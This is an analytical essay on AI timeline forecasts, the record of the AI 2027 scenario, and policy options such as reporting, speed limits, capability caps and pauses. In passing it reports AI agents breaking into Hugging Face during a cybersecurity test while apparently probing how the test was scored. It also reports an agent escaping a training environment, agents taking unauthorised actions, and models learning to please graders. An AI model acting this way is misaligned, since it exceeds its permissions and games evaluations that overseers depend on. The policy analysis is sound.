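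| Christiano (16 November) | Nearer 10% than 1% for a takeover within a year | Significantly higher at full speed without precautions |
| AI Futures Project (10 November) | A superhuman AI researcher is likely to arrive in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (10 November) | 35–65% for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
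| Mowshowitz (18 November) | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Later if companies or governments agree to slow down |
| Kokotajlo (27 November) | More than 50% for a software intelligence explosion within three years | Companies do not slow down substantially |
| Erdil (27 November) | 10–20% for a software intelligence explosion within three years | None stated |
| Erdil (27 November) | 2040 as the median date for full automation | None stated |

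The AI Futures Project considers AI a superhuman researcher when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

Erdil's median of 2040 is consistent with his 10–20% chance of something dramatic by 2029, because the median means he thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after then. He and Kokotajlo agree that either of their probabilities is high enough for civilisation to need a sensible plan, and that it doesn't have one.

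The short forecasts are not fully independent, because they draw partly on the same source, METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues say that the report influenced them more than any other single source, and it also helped to change Christiano's mind. The AI Futures Project used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, and the results ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from putting METR's estimate of the current speed-up into the group's own model, and the latest from extending a trend in Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity. If METR's central estimate is too high, most of these dates will be too early, and METR would not have been surprised by a much smaller speed-up.

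In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied why people differ so much about existential risk. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, but the speakers rarely disagreed about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology in similar terms. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow sample, but these two questions determine how long humans would have to react, and more evidence could in principle settle the first.

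### The record of *AI 2027*

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might go from useful assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The forecast is unusually detailed and can already be checked against events. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained in a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later, so slower progress than the scenario describes would not have surprised them.

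In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. They concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of their results were:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 (starting from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
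| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date by which a leading company would be worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of software research from AI | — | behind the predicted pace |

The scenario was least accurate on the coding test, where the predicted gain was 13 percentage points and the actual gain was 2.5. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, and most of the predictions that didn't involve numbers were on schedule.

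The 65% depends on how one combines the results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. Progress on METR's time horizon was either 1.04 or 0.66 times as fast as predicted, depending on whether one corrects an error in the graph that the group originally published. Lifland and Kokotajlo also assessed their own predictions, although they published every prediction and result so that others could check them.

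The pace then picked up, and by July a preliminary analysis put it at 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November the group calculated that the speed-up due to AI, which had been behind the scenario in February, was five months ahead of it. This is a good record for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction. So far the scenario has held up on its early stages, in which AI becomes a better programmer and earns more money, but its claims about superintelligence and loss of control remain untested.

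The same forecasters have changed their minds often. One milestone they track is the automated coder, AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and the August update give Kokotajlo's median dates:

| When he made the forecast | Median date for the automated coder | Time left |
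|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Nearly 4 years |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | A little over 2 years |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | 15 months |

In about eight months, his estimate of the time left fell by more than two and a half years. He had previously moved his median later, between the scenario's release and the start of 2026. Changing a forecast as evidence arrives is sensible, and the group announced that it would do so in both directions. But a government that planned around the January figure would have thought it had nearly four years, then learned in August that it had a little over one.

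Colleagues who use the same model can also disagree widely. In August, Kokotajlo was 90% confident that the automated coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland was 90% confident that it would arrive by October 2070. Because forecasts are this uncertain and changeable, a plan that works only if superintelligence comes in a particular year is equally fragile whether that year is 2027 or 2040.

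How long humans would have to react depends more on the time between milestones than on the date of the first. In February, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about a year, and Lifland's was about two. Each thought there was an even chance that it would take less than his estimate.

### One warning, from July to November

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

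The first responses were quick. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in the same month, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". In August, Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk published an independent investigation for METR and Redwood Research, which concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. Chan and colleagues cite two other reports, one by Anthropic in July on three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, and one by the UK AI Security Institute in August on agents that had taken unauthorised actions.

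The warning did not prevent further trouble at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment at the company in September. In response, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

Government action took longer and did less. On 29 September the White House published an accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles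 Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

In some ways this went well. People found out within weeks, outsiders were able to investigate, and nobody died. An actual failure by capable agents that does limited damage is close to the best kind of warning one could hope for. Yet four months later, neither the accord nor the lawsuit had required any company to change how it ran such agents. The lawsuit could eventually make carelessness expensive, but a court may take years to decide it, and by then OpenAI will have replaced the models involved many times.

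### How fast governments can act

If AI research ran at ten times today's pace, a rule that took one year to pass would arrive after ten years' worth of progress. The table shows the same calculation for some real response times.

| Response | Time taken | Progress in that time at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit after the break-in | About 4 months | More than 3 years |
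| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | About 1 year | About 10 years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years and 3 months | More than 32 years |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties to follow later. Even at the ordinary pace of AI progress, the proposal was partly outdated before it became law. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through this period, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely considered.

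Governments can act much faster in an emergency. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, and by Sunday evening American regulators had guaranteed all of its deposits. They could do this because the law already allowed it, they had staff who understood banks, and everyone could see that the bank had run out of money. None of these conditions holds for an intelligence explosion. Officials would first have to argue about whether anything unusual was happening, and then about whether they had the power to stop it.

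Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them when the evidence calls for it. They suggest emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI, along with war games to rehearse them. They also suggest that officials use AI to work faster. This would help with drafting and analysis, though it wouldn't shorten an election campaign or a constitutional court case. It would also make officials depend on the systems they were trying to regulate, which is one way gradual disempowerment could begin.

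Companies can move faster than any of these institutions, since a chief executive can stop a training run the same afternoon. For the next few years, the people who can intervene fastest will be those who lose the most money by doing so.

### Opening the window earlier

Better information would give humans more time to react without slowing AI. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies report a standard set of figures to governments and independent auditors. These would include the share of research that AI contributes, how fast software is improving, and how the company divides its spending between human researchers, experiments and running AI researchers. Companies would also have to report incidents and explain how they decide to give an internal system more freedom.

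Anthropic already publishes three measurements of this kind, covering how much of its research AI performs, how well people and software oversee the AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The company presents them as information the public will need if the world is to consider slowing down. Because publication is voluntary, a company can stop when the figures become embarrassing or commercially sensitive, which is also when outsiders would most want to see them.

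Inspectors who work inside the companies could fill some of the gaps. Chan and colleagues compare this to nuclear power, where American regulators station their own staff at the plants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the law should require such inspectors and that the company has started to work with some. Whether they give people outside the company more time to react will depend on whether they may tell those people when they notice the start of an intelligence explosion.

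The objections to reporting are weaker than those to most other measures. Reporting costs money, and a leak could help competitors and hostile states catch up. Reporting confidentially to a government reduces that risk but leaves the public dependent on that government to act.

### Making each round take longer

Amodei also wants what he calls speed limits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the wait could get longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that 14 days is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes the law should require.

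A wait of this kind lengthens each round of self-improvement. If a round now takes three months and research stops during the wait, a 14-day wait makes the round about 15% longer and a 90-day wait doubles it. The proportional effect grows as rounds get shorter. If AI could otherwise produce an improved successor every day, a 14-day wait would make each round 15 times as long.

| Compulsory wait | Most rounds possible in a year |
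|---|---|
| None | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

By Ord's argument, a minimum round length like this rules out runaway growth, because the rounds can't shrink towards zero. But it doesn't limit how much AI improves in each round, and 26 large improvements in a year would be far more than any legislature could follow.

Whether the rule works will depend on how it defines a new model, because companies can keep improving a model after its main training run. If the rule counts only major releases, a company could make hundreds of small changes between them and never have to wait. Counting every change would delay even ordinary repairs by two weeks.

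Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's main reasons were to improve the security around the model and its alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its developers intend, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The delay is modest, but unlike most proposals, it was carried out, and at some loss to the company.

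Chan and colleagues list stronger options that governments could prepare. Governments could cap how much AI may improve within a given period, or let a company continue only after it has shown that it can monitor its automated researchers. They could prepare to pause particular workloads in data centres, and require companies to run risky tests on networks with no outside connection.

### Limits on ability

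On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In Constantin's summary, the limits can rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company may pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards are good enough. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

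They need some way to measure ability, and they favour perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had put forward the week before. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options each time. Lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss:

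loss = ln(perplexity), so a perplexity of 8 is a loss of about 2.08

The measure's advantages are that it is a single number, it has fallen steadily for years, and it doesn't run out of difficult questions the way an ordinary test does. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't, so those terms would still have to be negotiated.

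Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also easy to game. Finally, the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, because a company that had reached it could keep improving its models that way.

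The last drawback is the most serious, because reinforcement learning is the stage of training that worries Christiano. Tests on versions of o3 suggest that reinforcement learning trains models to please whoever is grading them. A limit on loss alone could therefore allow models that predict text no better than before but pursue high scores more single-mindedly. Using other measurements alongside loss, as Pachocki suggested, would help.

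Even so, the exchange was useful because two fierce competitors published, within two weeks of each other, figures that companies normally keep private, and each said publicly that it might be necessary to hold AI back.

### Pausing, and what rivals would do

Christiano goes further and calls for a stop to improving training algorithms until they are secure. According to Constantin, Christiano admits that few people share this view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

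Christiano argues that the risk of theft is a reason to pause early, because a company that has not yet developed the methods for superintelligence has less for anyone to steal. Theft is usually an argument against pausing, since a thief who has copied the leader's methods can carry on while the leader waits. Christiano's argument is a convincing reason to fix security first, but a weaker reason to think a pause on developing algorithms would last, because researchers elsewhere can make the same discoveries independently.

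A company with a lead of about four months would probably fall behind if it paused alone for the six to twelve months that better security might take, and the new leader might be less careful. Anthropic's six-week delay was much shorter than that lead. A long pause has to include at least the leading American companies, and eventually China.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about much else, but they told Patel that the United States should stop antagonising China if it expects to need a global treaty. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline falls far short of an agreement that either side could verify, and inspectors would find it much harder to check what a data centre is computing than to count missiles.

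Whoever holds the power to slow AI could abuse it. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. That would concentrate power, which such rules should help to prevent, and most of the plausible routes to a coup already involve a head of government. Sharing the authority among courts, legislatures and several independent inspectors would make abuse harder, but each extra approval would use up some of the time left to react.

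### Acting too early or too late

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The discussion with Kokotajlo includes the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that starts before the public sees a reason for it may collapse, and the next one would be harder to arrange. An early pause would also delay any medicines and other benefits AI would have brought. Researchers may learn more about controlling powerful AI by studying more powerful systems than by thinking about weaker ones for another year.

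Waiting has a price too, and the forecasts allow a rough estimate of it. If Erdil's 10–20% chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years is spread evenly, the chance in any one year is:

1 − 0.9^(1/3) ≈ 3%

1 − 0.8^(1/3) ≈ 7%

If a government waits a year for clearer evidence, Erdil's estimate implies a 3–7% chance that the explosion starts before it acts. Christiano's implies about a one in three chance that superintelligence already exists by then. A reasonable person could prefer to wait if the risk were 3%, especially if people could still correct course after an explosion had begun. But it is hard to think of any other danger of comparable size for which a government would choose to wait when the chance was one in three.

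Better security, compulsory reporting and the legal power to halt a training run make sense under either estimate. They would do little harm if Erdil is right and full automation comes around 2040. They also take months or years to set up, so a government that waits until it is sure it needs them will probably not have them in time.
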